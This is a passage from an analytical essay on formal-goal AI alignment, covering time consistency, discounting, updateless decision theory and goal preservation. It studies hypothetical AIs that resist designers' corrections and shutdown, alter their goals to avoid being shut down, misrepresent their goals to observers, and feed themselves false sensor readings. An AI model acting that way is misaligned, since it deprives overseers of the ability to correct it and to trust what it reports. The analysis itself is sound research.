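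A reader of the dialogue objected to that dependence. The scheme constrains AI₀ so much that AI₀ probably has to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work at all. The reader wanted an AI that people could make just capable enough to end the emergency directly, with biotechnology or computer security, which seemed to the reader much easier than solving embedded agency and building a successor. In AI₀'s position, the reader would need to become a lot smarter before even starting to solve those problems, and would then write code for a system that could intervene directly. The objection seems right about the difficulty. A direct intervention usually needs somebody to watch what happens and adjust, which an AI that halts after one command can't do, so the one-shot design more or less forces AI₀ to build a successor.

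It also forces AI₀ to hand over every later decision. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), if the two agents share values, this is rational only when AI₀ totally trusts the other agent's beliefs, and if they don't, only when the two are almost perfectly aligned.

### Running the AI again

An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, contains a variant in which the single decision can be to run the same AI again with different inputs. This AI takes an observation and the person's original question and answer, and returns an action. The formula scores an action by showing it to the hypothetical person along with a hypothesis about the world. The person returns a function that produces a number, and the formula limits the number's size so that a wrongly located answer cannot dominate by producing an enormous one. Leake worried that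 the person might not know what number to give, so she suggested showing two actions at a time, in both orders, and counting a preference only when the two answers agree.

The one-shot design avoids the question of keeping to a plan only as long as the AI runs once. If each run can start another with a newer observation, the chain of runs is a sequential agent, with each run as a time step. Every run evaluates the same formula but fills in its own observation. All the runs have the same goal if the observation only serves as evidence about some settled fact, but their goals may differ if it helps to determine what the formula refers to. An earlier run that disagreed with a later one could then choose inputs that made the later run act as the earlier one wanted.

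### Formulas that contain "now", "I" or "my inputs"

Suppose a formula scores outcomes by the number of lamps lit in a building one hour from now. At noon it scores the lamps lit at one o'clock, and at half past twelve it scores the lamps lit at half past one. An AI with this goal might overload the circuit at noon because the bulbs would last until just after one. At half past twelve, that choice would score badly, even though the AI had learned nothing new and nobody had changed the formula. In the AI's decision rule, only the probabilities P_t were supposed to change with time, but the word "now" makes the score U implicitly depend on *t* as well.

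The word "I" creates the same problem across copies. Two copies of a program with the goal "I hold the key" have opposed preferences even though their code is identical. If an AI with this goal copied itself to get help, the copy would be a rival. The meaning of "my inputs" depends on which machine is running the code and which wires lead into it, so a hardware upgrade could change what the AI pursues.

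The remedy is to replace these words with descriptions that refer to the same thing no matter who evaluates them or when. One example is "the lamps lit in this building at 13:00 on 1 March 2030", with the building's coordinates in place of "this building". QACI does something similar when it identifies the AI by a string of data to be found somewhere in the universe.

Some cases are ambiguous in English, but a formal goal has to settle on one meaning. The AI that acts on Anna's latest letter has a fixed goal if the formula scores each day's actions by the letter that is latest on that day. But the formula could instead score all actions, including future ones, by the letter that is latest *now*. An AI with that goal would try on Monday to stop itself from obeying a letter that arrives on Friday, and on Friday it would try to undo what it had done on Monday.

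### Rewards that lose value with delay

A formula most often refers to "now" because of discounting. An AI that might run forever could collect infinite total reward, and infinite totals can't be compared, so designers often give later rewards less weight. Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days, and the AI can choose between a reward of 10 on day 5 and a reward of 15 on day 6.

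| Day of evaluation | 10 on day 5 | 15 on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 7.50 |

The AI knows everything about both rewards from the start. On day 0 it plans to wait for the reward of 15, on day 4 it is indifferent between the two, and on day 5 it takes the reward of 10.

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to weights that depend on how far away a reward is rather than on its calendar date. He might value champagne next 26 September because it is his birthday or because it is a certain number of days away. His birthday stays fixed while the number of days left shrinks, so only a weight based on the days left can change as time passes. In the AI example, the same curve could be measured from launch instead of from the present, giving a weight of 1/(1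 + days since launch). The AI would then compare 1.67 with 2.14 every day and always wait for the 15.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, found the exact condition. Write d_t^k for the weight that an agent at time *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. The weights are time consistent if, in every environment, the best policies by the weights of any two times agree about every situation that arises from the later of those times onward. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when, for each *k*, there is a number α_k such that

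d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for all t ≥ k

So as the agent ages, it may rescale all the remaining weights by a common factor, but the ratios between them have to stay the same. In the example, the ratio of day 5's weight to day 6's is 7/6, or about 1.17, when the AI calculates it on day 0, but 2 on day 5. The preference reverses because the later reward is 1.5 times the earlier one, which falls between those two ratios. Whenever such a ratio changes, some pair of rewards produces a reversal, which is roughly how the proof works.

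If the weights depend only on delay, each weight must be a constant fraction γ of the one before, because the condition requires a shift of one day to multiply every weight by the same factor. With γ = 0.9, the AI compares 5.90 with 7.97 on day 0 and 10 with 13.5 on day 5, so it chooses to wait on both days. With γ = 0.5, it prefers the 10 on both days, so an impatient AI can also be consistent. Strotz had already derived the constant-fraction result for continuous time and called it the "harmony case".

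The choice of horizon also affects whether an agent keeps to its plan. An agent that counts all rewards until a fixed date and none after it is time consistent, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. This requires knowing the lifetime in advance. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead avoids this requirement but can behave absurdly. Lattimore and Hutter describe a choice between collecting a reward now and waiting, where the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step would collect 3/4 at the third step.

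They add that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and seldom run into serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards like these. Small errors in the weights, such as rounding errors, also do limited damage. The loss, as judged at the start, is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, plus the change from the first step to the last. But these changes add up, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which the loss comes close to this limit and grows with the number of steps. An AI meant to run for centuries could accumulate errors over far more steps than a chess program does.

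The weights that Leake uses in QACI also decline with time. She divides importance among the steps of a computation that runs all possible universes, and a step's share falls with the square of its number. She counts the steps from the start of the computation, so these weights would not change if the AI ran for a long time.

### Living with inconsistency

Strotz described two ways an agent can plan if it knows it will change its mind. It can bind its future self, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or it can give up on plans it won't follow and choose the best of the rest. Strotz thought people bind themselves less often than one would expect because the future is uncertain and they want to keep their options open.

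Lattimore and Hutter treat the second approach as a game in which each time step is a separate player with its own weights. In their example, the agent can immediately take the reward sequence 4, 0, 0, or move on and choose at the second step between 1, 3, 0 and 1, 1, 3. Its first-step weights are 2, 1 and 2, which give these sequences values of 8, 5 and 9. It would like to move on and get the 9, but at the second step it will weight the second and third rewards by 3 and 1, so it will pick 1, 3, 0, which is worth only 5 by its first-step weights. A sensible agent therefore takes the 8 immediately.

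Some policy of this kind always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. The agent that looks two steps ahead has two, one that collects the reward at odd steps and one that collects it at even steps, and they yield different total rewards. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights. An AI that can edit its own code can also easily commit itself to a plan, so it might not stay inconsistent for long.

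### A fixed goal and a changed plan

Removing "now" from the formula doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep to its plan. Besides putting things off, economists recognise a second kind of inconsistency, in which people plan which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold (Shefrin, 2025). An AI can do this even when its goal is fixed and it updates its beliefs correctly.

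The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You hear about this only once the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

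½ × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100) = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. Someone who would have chosen the policy of paying before the toss, and who wants nothing but money throughout, now has a reason to keep the $100.

This doesn't happen in ordinary cases. The expected score of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing the agent might observe, and usually each term depends only on what the policy does after that observation. The agent can then wait for the observation and maximise the one term that is left. In Nesov's case, the term for heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. An agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it drops that term and ignores an effect that its earlier self would have counted. An agent that follows the decision rule with P_t does this, so a fixed U alone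 doesn't make it time consistent.

Whether this is inconsistent depends on what counts as relevant learning. The agent has learned that the coin landed tails, which is more than the agent in the discounting example learned. Those who would refuse think this is a good reason to change the plan.

The same structure can arise with an imperfect predictor. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a lottery with two tickets left, at $100 each, and a prize of $10,000. A friend buys one for you while you are out, it loses, and the friend asks for the $100 back. Most people would probably pay, although other commenters pointed out that paying also has ordinary benefits because the friendship continues. For an AI, the predictor could be another program with a copy of its code.

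### Choosing the policy in advance

Five months after Nesov's post, by the dates in *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined an AI that has access to its own source code and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output string. His proposal became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a version of it in two steps. Before looking at X, the AI scores every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and keeps the best:

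f* = argmax_f Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a possible course of events, and M(f, E) is its probability if the AI implements *f*. The AI then receives X and outputs f*(X). The formula uses only the AI's starting beliefs, so it contains no P_t. In Nesov's case, the mapping under which the AI pays after tails scores 4,950 and the one under which it refuses scores 0, so the AI pays.

An updateless AI still responds to evidence. Its policy can include "if Friday's report arrives, switch from A to B". It ordinarily acts as an AI that updates would, and differs only where behaviour in one situation affects what happens in another.

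Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it. Both of these better-known theories recommend refusing, because paying has no benefit by either standard once the coin has landed. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an AI that followed either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand, so it would have an incentive to modify itself in advance.

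Computing McAllister's version directly would take far too much computation. With ten-bit inputs and a yes-or-no output, there are 2^1024 mappings to score, or about 10^308. A real AI would need to approximate f* without listing every mapping.

### The case against updatelessness

Critics think the theory addresses the wrong question. In Nesov's comment thread, one side argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you have to pay when the time comes. The other side replied that the coin has already landed, so being that sort of person no longer gains you anything. *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a related criticism of a close relative of Dai's theory, using two transparent boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box. Whatever you see, taking both gets you $1,000 more. People who take only the second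 box nearly always end up richer, but the essay denies that this makes their choice rational, because they face better options to begin with.

Defenders of paying use a variant of Nesov's case that removes the loss. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100 and then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This is good evidence that ignoring what you would have done had things gone differently can lose you money. It doesn't settle the original case, where someone who pays after tails loses $100.

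*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats the recommendation to pay as cooperation with one's past self, which leaves the usual account of rational choice unchanged. On this reading, an updateless agent follows Strotz's first strategy without actually binding itself. It acts as if it had, even though it never had the chance to. The agent behaves the same way under either description, and for someone building an AI, the behaviour matters more than the label.

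A more practical difficulty concerns beings the AI never meets. One commenter invented "No-mega", which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so refusing is the better policy once *p* exceeds about 0.33. An agent that updates can forget about No-mega when Omega turns up, but an updateless agent has to keep counting No-mega at its original probability. Defenders answered that a being with the opposite habits is about as likely, so the two cancel. That may be true, but nobody has a principled way to assign these probabilities, and the AI's conduct could depend on them for as long as it runs.

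It is also unclear how far back the AI should go for its starting beliefs. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from, since the coin has already landed by the time anyone calculates. Nesov stipulated that the coin could be deterministic, in which case heads was never physically possible and the probabilities express only ignorance. Omega could also use the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An AI that has computed the digit would then have to act on beliefs from before it did the computation, but it also needs computation to find its best policy. People have argued both for and against letting an agent update on mathematical facts it has worked out. A formal-goal AI cannot avoid the issue, because nearly all its uncertainty about its goal is mathematical.

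Leake's design fixes a starting point, so nobody has to choose one. When AI₀ writes AI₁'s program, it chooses a mapping from inputs to outputs before AI₁ has observed anything. Even if AI₀ reasons in the ordinary way, it would build an AI₁ that pays Omega after tails, provided it expects such encounters and the coin toss comes after the launch. But if the coin landed tails before the launch and AI₀ has read about it in its copy of Wikipedia, AI₀ has no more reason to build an AI that pays than a person has after the toss, unless AI₀ is itself updateless.

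## Whether the AI would have reason to keep its goal

An AI that can rewrite its own code can presumably also rewrite the part that states its goal. Designers could try to lock that part, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent AI from finding a way to change it. They think it is more robust to build an AI that doesn't want to make harmful changes. According to a well-known argument, most capable AIs would not want to change their goals anyway, because having a goal gives an AI a reason to keep it.

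### The goal-preservation argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro listed goal preservation among the drives he expected in any sufficiently intelligent system. By "drive" he meant a tendency, which need not involve any feeling. Some readers still found the word too human, and *Instrumental succession* describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the drives as "instrumental values", which help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Bostrom called goal preservation "goal-content integrity". As *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the reasoning, an agent is more likely to act on its present goals in the future if it still has them.

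The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent judges its options by the goal it has now.
2. It foresees that if its goal changed, it would act differently later.
3. Those later acts would score worse by the goal it has now.
4. So it avoids the change.

For example, a man who hates violence would refuse a pill that made him enjoy it, because he can foresee that he would hurt people. He doesn't need any special attachment to his own character to refuse.

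The argument applies whether or not the goal is a good one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, to answer people who expect a clever enough AI to notice that computing digits of π forever is pointless. An AI with the π goal would use its intelligence to find digits, and nothing in that goal would give it a reason to avoid pointless activity.

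The first two premises describe how an agent evaluates its future, and designers could build an AI that evaluates its future differently. The premises are easy to take for granted because people mostly satisfy them.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of which goal or policy it will have at the next step. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1 and counts for less than the one before by a constant factor γ, so the agent's discounting is time consistent. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a program that improves with experience is still following one rule, which already specifies what it will do after each possible experience.

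They compare three value functions, which are ways for the agent to put a number on an action at time *t*:

Hedonistic: E_same[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k) ]

Ignorant: E_same[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

Realistic: E_true[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

Here *h*_k is everything that has happened up to step *k* except the modifications, and *u*_t is the agent's goal at time *t*. E_same is an average over the futures the agent would expect if its present policy chose every later action. E_true is an average over the futures it would expect if the policy in place at each later step chose that step's action.

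Suppose an AI looks after a seed bank, and its goal's score is the fraction of samples that can still germinate. If it keeps this goal, the score will be 0.8. It could instead switch to a goal whose score is always 1. It would then have no reason to look after the freezers, and the fraction of samples that can germinate would fall to 0.1.

| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy it expects to act later | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice |
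|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | its present one | 0.8 | 1.0 | switches |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | 0.8 | 0.8 | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present one | the one it will have by then | 0.8 | 0.1 | keeps |

The hedonistic agent violates the first premise, since it counts the satisfaction of whatever goal it will have. Everitt and colleagues proved that no policy beats switching to the goal that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, that policy collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most that any agent in the model can get. A version of the theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later conduct. In their example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it reset its goal by submitting a command. After that, it has no use for chess and only needs to prevent anyone from restoring the old goal.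 In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its scores and might be very hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not mind whether people shut it down. The theorem doesn't determine which would happen.

The ignorant agent violates the second premise. It judges the future by its present goal, but it expects to keep tending the seeds however it changes its own code. If its goal and the policies it can choose don't depend on past modifications, it provably assigns the same value to a course of action when one self-modification is replaced with another. So it is indifferent between modifications, and a trivial advantage can determine which one it makes. Suppose deleting the goal freed some memory, which raised the AI's expected score from 0.8 to 0.801. The AI would delete the goal, and its actual score would be about 0.1. Accidents also count as modifications, such as when a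 Mars rover damages its own computer by driving into a rock.

Only the realistic agent satisfies both premises. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is the best one by its original goal, its actions under every later policy will be just as good by that goal. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy selects the best action by the original goal. Switching to a policy that acted worse after some possible observation would lower the expected score, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. The current policy therefore won't lead to that switch, so the next policy also selects the best actions, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after it.

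Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that the realistic agent does well by its original goal, since that is what it maximises. The theorem still adds to Omohundro's argument because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that runs faster and behaves the same, and its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification.

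All three agents can start with the same formula, so writing the goal in mathematics doesn't determine whether the AI will keep it. The decision rule for a formal-goal AI uses the present U, as the first premise requires, but to have a reason to keep its goal, the AI also needs a world-model in which its own code affects what it does. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect the agents themselves are typically ignorant of this effect. Leake's confined AI₀ is close to such an agent. If the confinement works, AI₀ has no later steps at which to act on a changed goal, but if the confinement fails during a long computation, AI₀ could damage itself without having considered the consequences.

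### What the realistic agent might still change

The theorem about realistic agents assumes, among other strong conditions, that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. An AI that wants to keep its goal may still fail to, because it cannot verify the system it is turning into.

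The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent will reach. A replacement policy could behave badly in a situation that its own actions prevent from arising. This does no harm in the model, but a real AI might be mistaken about which situations it will encounter.

Even if all the conditions hold, the realistic agent protects its original goal from designers who intend to change it. Suppose the designers plan to replace the seed bank AI's goal every month with a better one learned from feedback. In January the AI judges the future by January's goal, so it has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns from feedback. It would resist the designers' corrections for the same reason.

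An AI with a goal like QACI can learn without changing its goal, because it revises only its estimate of the expression's value and not the expression itself. This is an advantage over replacing one goal with another.

Exploration is harder to protect. Designers sometimes make an agent try actions at random so that it won't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. A realistic agent may edit out these trials if it believes they lower its expected score. A formal-goal AI would have the same reason to remove them, and if its world-model was wrong, it might never find out.

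An AI may have reason to change its formula if the formula contains "now". At noon, the AI that scores lamps lit an hour from now would want its later self to keep caring about one o'clock. If it could edit its code then, it would replace "an hour from now" with "one o'clock today", which would give it a different goal from the one its designers wrote. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose discount weights change over time. The goal-preservation argument supports keeping what the formula means when the AI gets to edit it, which isn't always what the formula would have meant later.

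### Keeping the goal and falsifying the inputs

The theorem about realistic agents concerns changes to the goal. Everitt and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out the chess AI changing the chess program to report a win after every move. The AI would still have its original goal of receiving high rewards.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this possibility in 2011 with a device they called a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Suppose the seed bank AI's goal gives it 1 point for each day on which its input shows the freezer thermometer at −18°C. If it runs the freezers properly, its input will show −18°C on 95% of days. If it uses the box to feed itself a constant −18°C, its input will show that every day. The AI would average 0.95 points a day without the box and 1 point with it, so it uses the box.

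The AI knows that the seeds will die, but its goal depends only on the reading, so it has no reason to care about them. It also has no reason to switch to a goal about seeds, because switching would lower its score on the reading goal by 0.05 a day. It therefore keeps the goal it has, which makes the mistake permanent.

This objection applies fully to an AI with a formal goal. "The number on this wire is −18" is much easier to write in mathematics than "the seeds are alive", so a designer who wants a formula may be tempted to define the goal in terms of the AI's inputs. Everitt and colleagues think that goals offer some protection if they can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. For example, the seed bank formula could withhold the score on any day after the AI had used the box. This would prevent only the kinds of tampering that the designers could describe in advance.

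If the formula picks out the right person and data, QACI gives the AI no reason to falsify its inputs, because a false observation would only make the AI's estimate worse.

### Whether it is irrational to abandon a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can rely only on means-rationality, because their argument is supposed to hold for almost any goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, because it takes the means to the goal while it has the goal, and means-rationality doesn't require it to pursue a goal it no longer has.

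In the forum discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and stops on the second day because she no longer wants a blue wall. On the paper's view, she was never irrational. The critic thinks she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and had to press the button to get one.

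Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to your goal. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because abandoning a goal doesn't make you fail at it while you still have it. The critic answers that means-rationality concerns whether you take the necessary means, and Marian neglected one on the first day, regardless of what happened to her on the second.

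The paper's position is less strange on the "wide-scope" reading of means-rationality, which rules out the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination, one of which is to drop the end, but notes that they don't all seem equally rational. Even on this reading, the critic can say that Marian violated the requirement for as long as she still had the goal and knew what the button did.

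Other commenters asked what such an agent would compute. Suppose two actions each make ten paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. An agent that counts only the next step is indifferent between them, but one that counts paperclips over its whole life will avoid the change, because afterwards the agent would make no more paperclips. An agent usually needs to look only two steps ahead to avoid the change.

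One commenter noticed an exception. An AI that has to make paperclips without killing anyone could drop the rule against killing if none of its later options would make more paperclips by killing. The change would be harmless as long as the AI was right about those options, but relying on that is worrying.

Another commenter compared two things an agent could maximise:

E[ Σ_t V_t0(s_t) ] and E[ Σ_t V_t(s_t) ]

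Here *s*_t is the state of the world at time *t*, and V_t is the agent's goal at that time. An agent that scores every state by its initial goal, V_t0, will protect that goal, roughly as the realistic agent does. One that scores each state by the goal it has at the time will immediately want an easy goal, roughly like the hedonistic agent. The commenter thought nobody had found a satisfactory formula for an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, but only because it mispredicts what it will do.

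Southan replied that the argument isn't about any specific utility function and isn't a prediction of what an AI will do. Southan also granted that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goal for reasons other than means-rationality.

Given those concessions, the objection is weak against an AI built to have a formal goal. The designers choose the decision rule, and with a fixed U the rule scores a future with a blue wall higher than one without, whatever the AI will want by then. The AI would press the button, and whether refusing would have been irrational makes no practical difference. The objection is stronger against predicting how an AI will behave only from the fact that it is rational and has some goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to do.

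### Agents with several goals

Predictions about AIs in general also have to allow for AIs with more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the related argument that AIs will resist being switched off. It points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, so one needs to know what else the agent wants and how much. The same objection applies to the argument that AIs will preserve their goals. A woman who wants to be a concert pianist and also to see her children grow up might best satisfy her desires overall by losing her interest in the piano.

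*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, suggests that the general argument still has some force. Gallow supposes that an agent's intrinsic desires are selected at random and uses decision theory to work out what it would tend to choose. He finds a bias towards preserving its desires, in line with Bostrom's conjecture. But a bias allows many exceptions, and it doesn't establish whether a particular AI will be one of them.

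There is less doubt that an AI with a single formal goal would have reason to keep it, because the formal expression already weighs everything that counts. An AI in the pianist's position would have a formula for trading music against time with the children, and no separate interest in music to lose. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments like Bostrom's require an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The decision rule of a formal-goal AI provides that account, since one action promotes the goal better than another if its expected score is higher.

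### Why a capable AI would have a fixed goal at all

The goal-preservation argument starts with an agent that already judges everything by one goal, and critics have asked why a capable AI should be like that. Much of the writing on AI risk assumes an outer loop with a fixed goal that directs all of the AI's reasoning and planning. People are far more capable than other apes, yet they don't seem to have this structure. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. They can use the same reasoning skills to plan a wedding or prove a theorem, without one final purpose that both serve.

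Whether the AI would have reason to keep its goal matters for safety because an AI that protects a wrong goal would be much more dangerous than one without a fixed goal, which might be open to persuasion or unsure about morality in the way people are.

One answer is that unstable goals tend to become stable, because an AI whose goal keeps changing can have a reason to give itself a fixed one. For example, an AI that wants a reservoir full on even days and empty on odd days will pump the same water in and out forever. On an even day, it would serve its current goal better by deleting the odd-day goal, and on an odd day by deleting the even-day goal. It therefore has a reason to end the alternation every day, though the goal it would keep depends on the day. It might also settle on a compromise, such as keeping the reservoir half full.

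This answer assumes that each day the AI cares about later days. If the even-day AI cared only about today's water level, it would have no reason to interfere with tomorrow. The answer also assumes that the AI can edit its own goals. People mostly can't, so the fact that human goals change is weak evidence about what people would do if they could. Some would probably fix a few commitments permanently and leave the rest alone.

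A second answer is that an agent can have large effects on the world only if its actions add up over time, which they won't do if it keeps undoing its own work. On this view, processes that favour effective systems will also favour systems that behave as if they had a stable goal. This tendency is plausible but not guaranteed. An agent that stops looking once it finds a good enough option can endorse its own way of choosing without maximising anything.

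Other people defend the assumption only as a convenience. Fixed-goal agents are simpler to analyse, and an AI with shifting aims would still find money, computing power and survival useful for most of those aims. That seems a fair reason to study such agents, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build one by accident.

Others expect trained systems to have a broad range of values whose influence depends on the situation, rather than a single fixed goal. On this view, when a system meets a new kind of problem, its existing values may lead it to adopt a new one that helps with that problem, as long as the new value doesn't override them in other situations. The two views are compatible if the first very capable AIs have no single goal but much more advanced ones do. The arguments don't settle the question, and the answer may depend on how developers train the system.

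Formal-goal alignment doesn't need fixed goals to emerge, because Leake wants designers to put one in deliberately. But if the critics are right, capable AIs could exist without a fixed goal, and the designers would be choosing a kind of AI that is unusually hard to correct. That is an argument against building such an AI, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to give up its goal once built.

If the critics are right, an AI with a fixed formal goal could also be harder to build. If developers have to train such an AI instead of writing it from scratch, training might give it a collection of values that depend on the situation, alongside the formula.

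### When changing the goal serves it

Even a realistic agent with a single formal goal can have a reason to change it, because the third premise is sometimes false. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an AI might modify its goal to bargain, make credible promises and threats, or resist blackmail.

Suppose an AI's goal is to have as many working seed vaults as possible, and it has 100. An extortionist who can destroy 50 of them demands 30. If the AI hands over the 30, it keeps 70. If it refuses and he carries out the threat, it keeps 50. By its present goal it should give in, and an extortionist who can read that goal knows this. Now suppose the AI visibly rewrites its goal so that giving in to extortion ranks below losing every vault. He can no longer gain anything by threatening it, and if destroying vaults takes him some effort or resources, he will probably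 leave it alone. The AI expects to keep 100 vaults if it changes its goal and 70 if it doesn't, so by its present goal it has reason to make the change.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because they assume that the agent's changes to itself never affect what it observes. That assumption rules out an extortionist who reads the AI's code before deciding whether to threaten it. They describe the assumption as mainly technical and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It would be a poor assumption for an AI that has to deal with other AIs that can inspect it.

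Often the AI could get the same benefit by changing its policy instead of its goal. An updateless AI, which chooses its whole policy in advance, could adopt the rule "never pay extortionists". This works if the extortionist can predict the policy. If he can only read the goal, or suspects the AI would abandon its rule under pressure, a changed goal may be more convincing.

Bargaining can require an AI to replace its goal entirely. Two AIs with different goals might each expect to score 0.2 on their own goal if they fight and 0.5 if they share resources. If neither trusts the other to keep a contract, both could adopt the same compromise goal and let each other verify the change. Neither could plan to switch back later, because the other could not then rely on the agreement. Both AIs would meet the definition of goal drift, even though each changed its goal because it expected the change to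 serve the original one.

The threat of shutdown can have a similar effect, as a commenter on Southan's post mentioned. The AI in the earlier example scores 0.8 if it keeps its goal and 0.1, by that goal, if it switches to one that always returns 1. If people have a 90% chance of discovering that the AI has its present goal, and would then shut it down, leaving it with a score of 0, keeping the goal is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and switching is worth 0.1. The realistic agent should switch, though it would prefer a replacement goal that people would tolerate and that protected more of the seeds.

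In each of these cases, the AI gains by changing its goal only if others can observe that goal. If they can't, it may do better to misrepresent the goal. The goals of today's language models are hard to read, even for the companies that train them. A goal written as one explicit formula would be much easier to inspect, so an AI with such a goal would have more strategic reasons than most AIs to rewrite it.

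## Passing the goal to a modified self or a successor

An AI can lose its goal even when it has good reason to keep it. Everitt and colleagues make the strong assumption that the agent knows what each modification would do. An AI would normally rewrite its planner or build a replacement to get plans it could not have found itself, so it can't know in advance what those plans will be.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

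The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its exact moves, or they could have played as well as it did. They ran it anyway because they knew how it searched through possible games, and could conclude from this that it would choose moves likely to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses this example to explain the term in its title, which means reasoning about a system much like oneself without being able to predict its exact outputs. The term is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that authors could not write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than themselves.

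*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Such an agent needs to justify a successor with a general statement that begins "for every action the successor takes", because it can't do so by listing the successor's actions. Leake's one-shot AI would need such a statement about the AI it launches.

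A general statement about a successor's actions has to cover actions that nobody has thought of, so it is natural to want a proof. Researchers at MIRI therefore began with agents that take an action only after proving that it serves their goal, and soon found that Löb's theorem, published in 1955, was an obstacle.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a system of axioms and rules that is strong enough to describe its own proofs, as ordinary arithmetic is. People who use T generally believe that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem limits how much of this belief T itself can prove:

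If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

So a consistent theory T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves, which means it can't prove in general that its own theorems are true.

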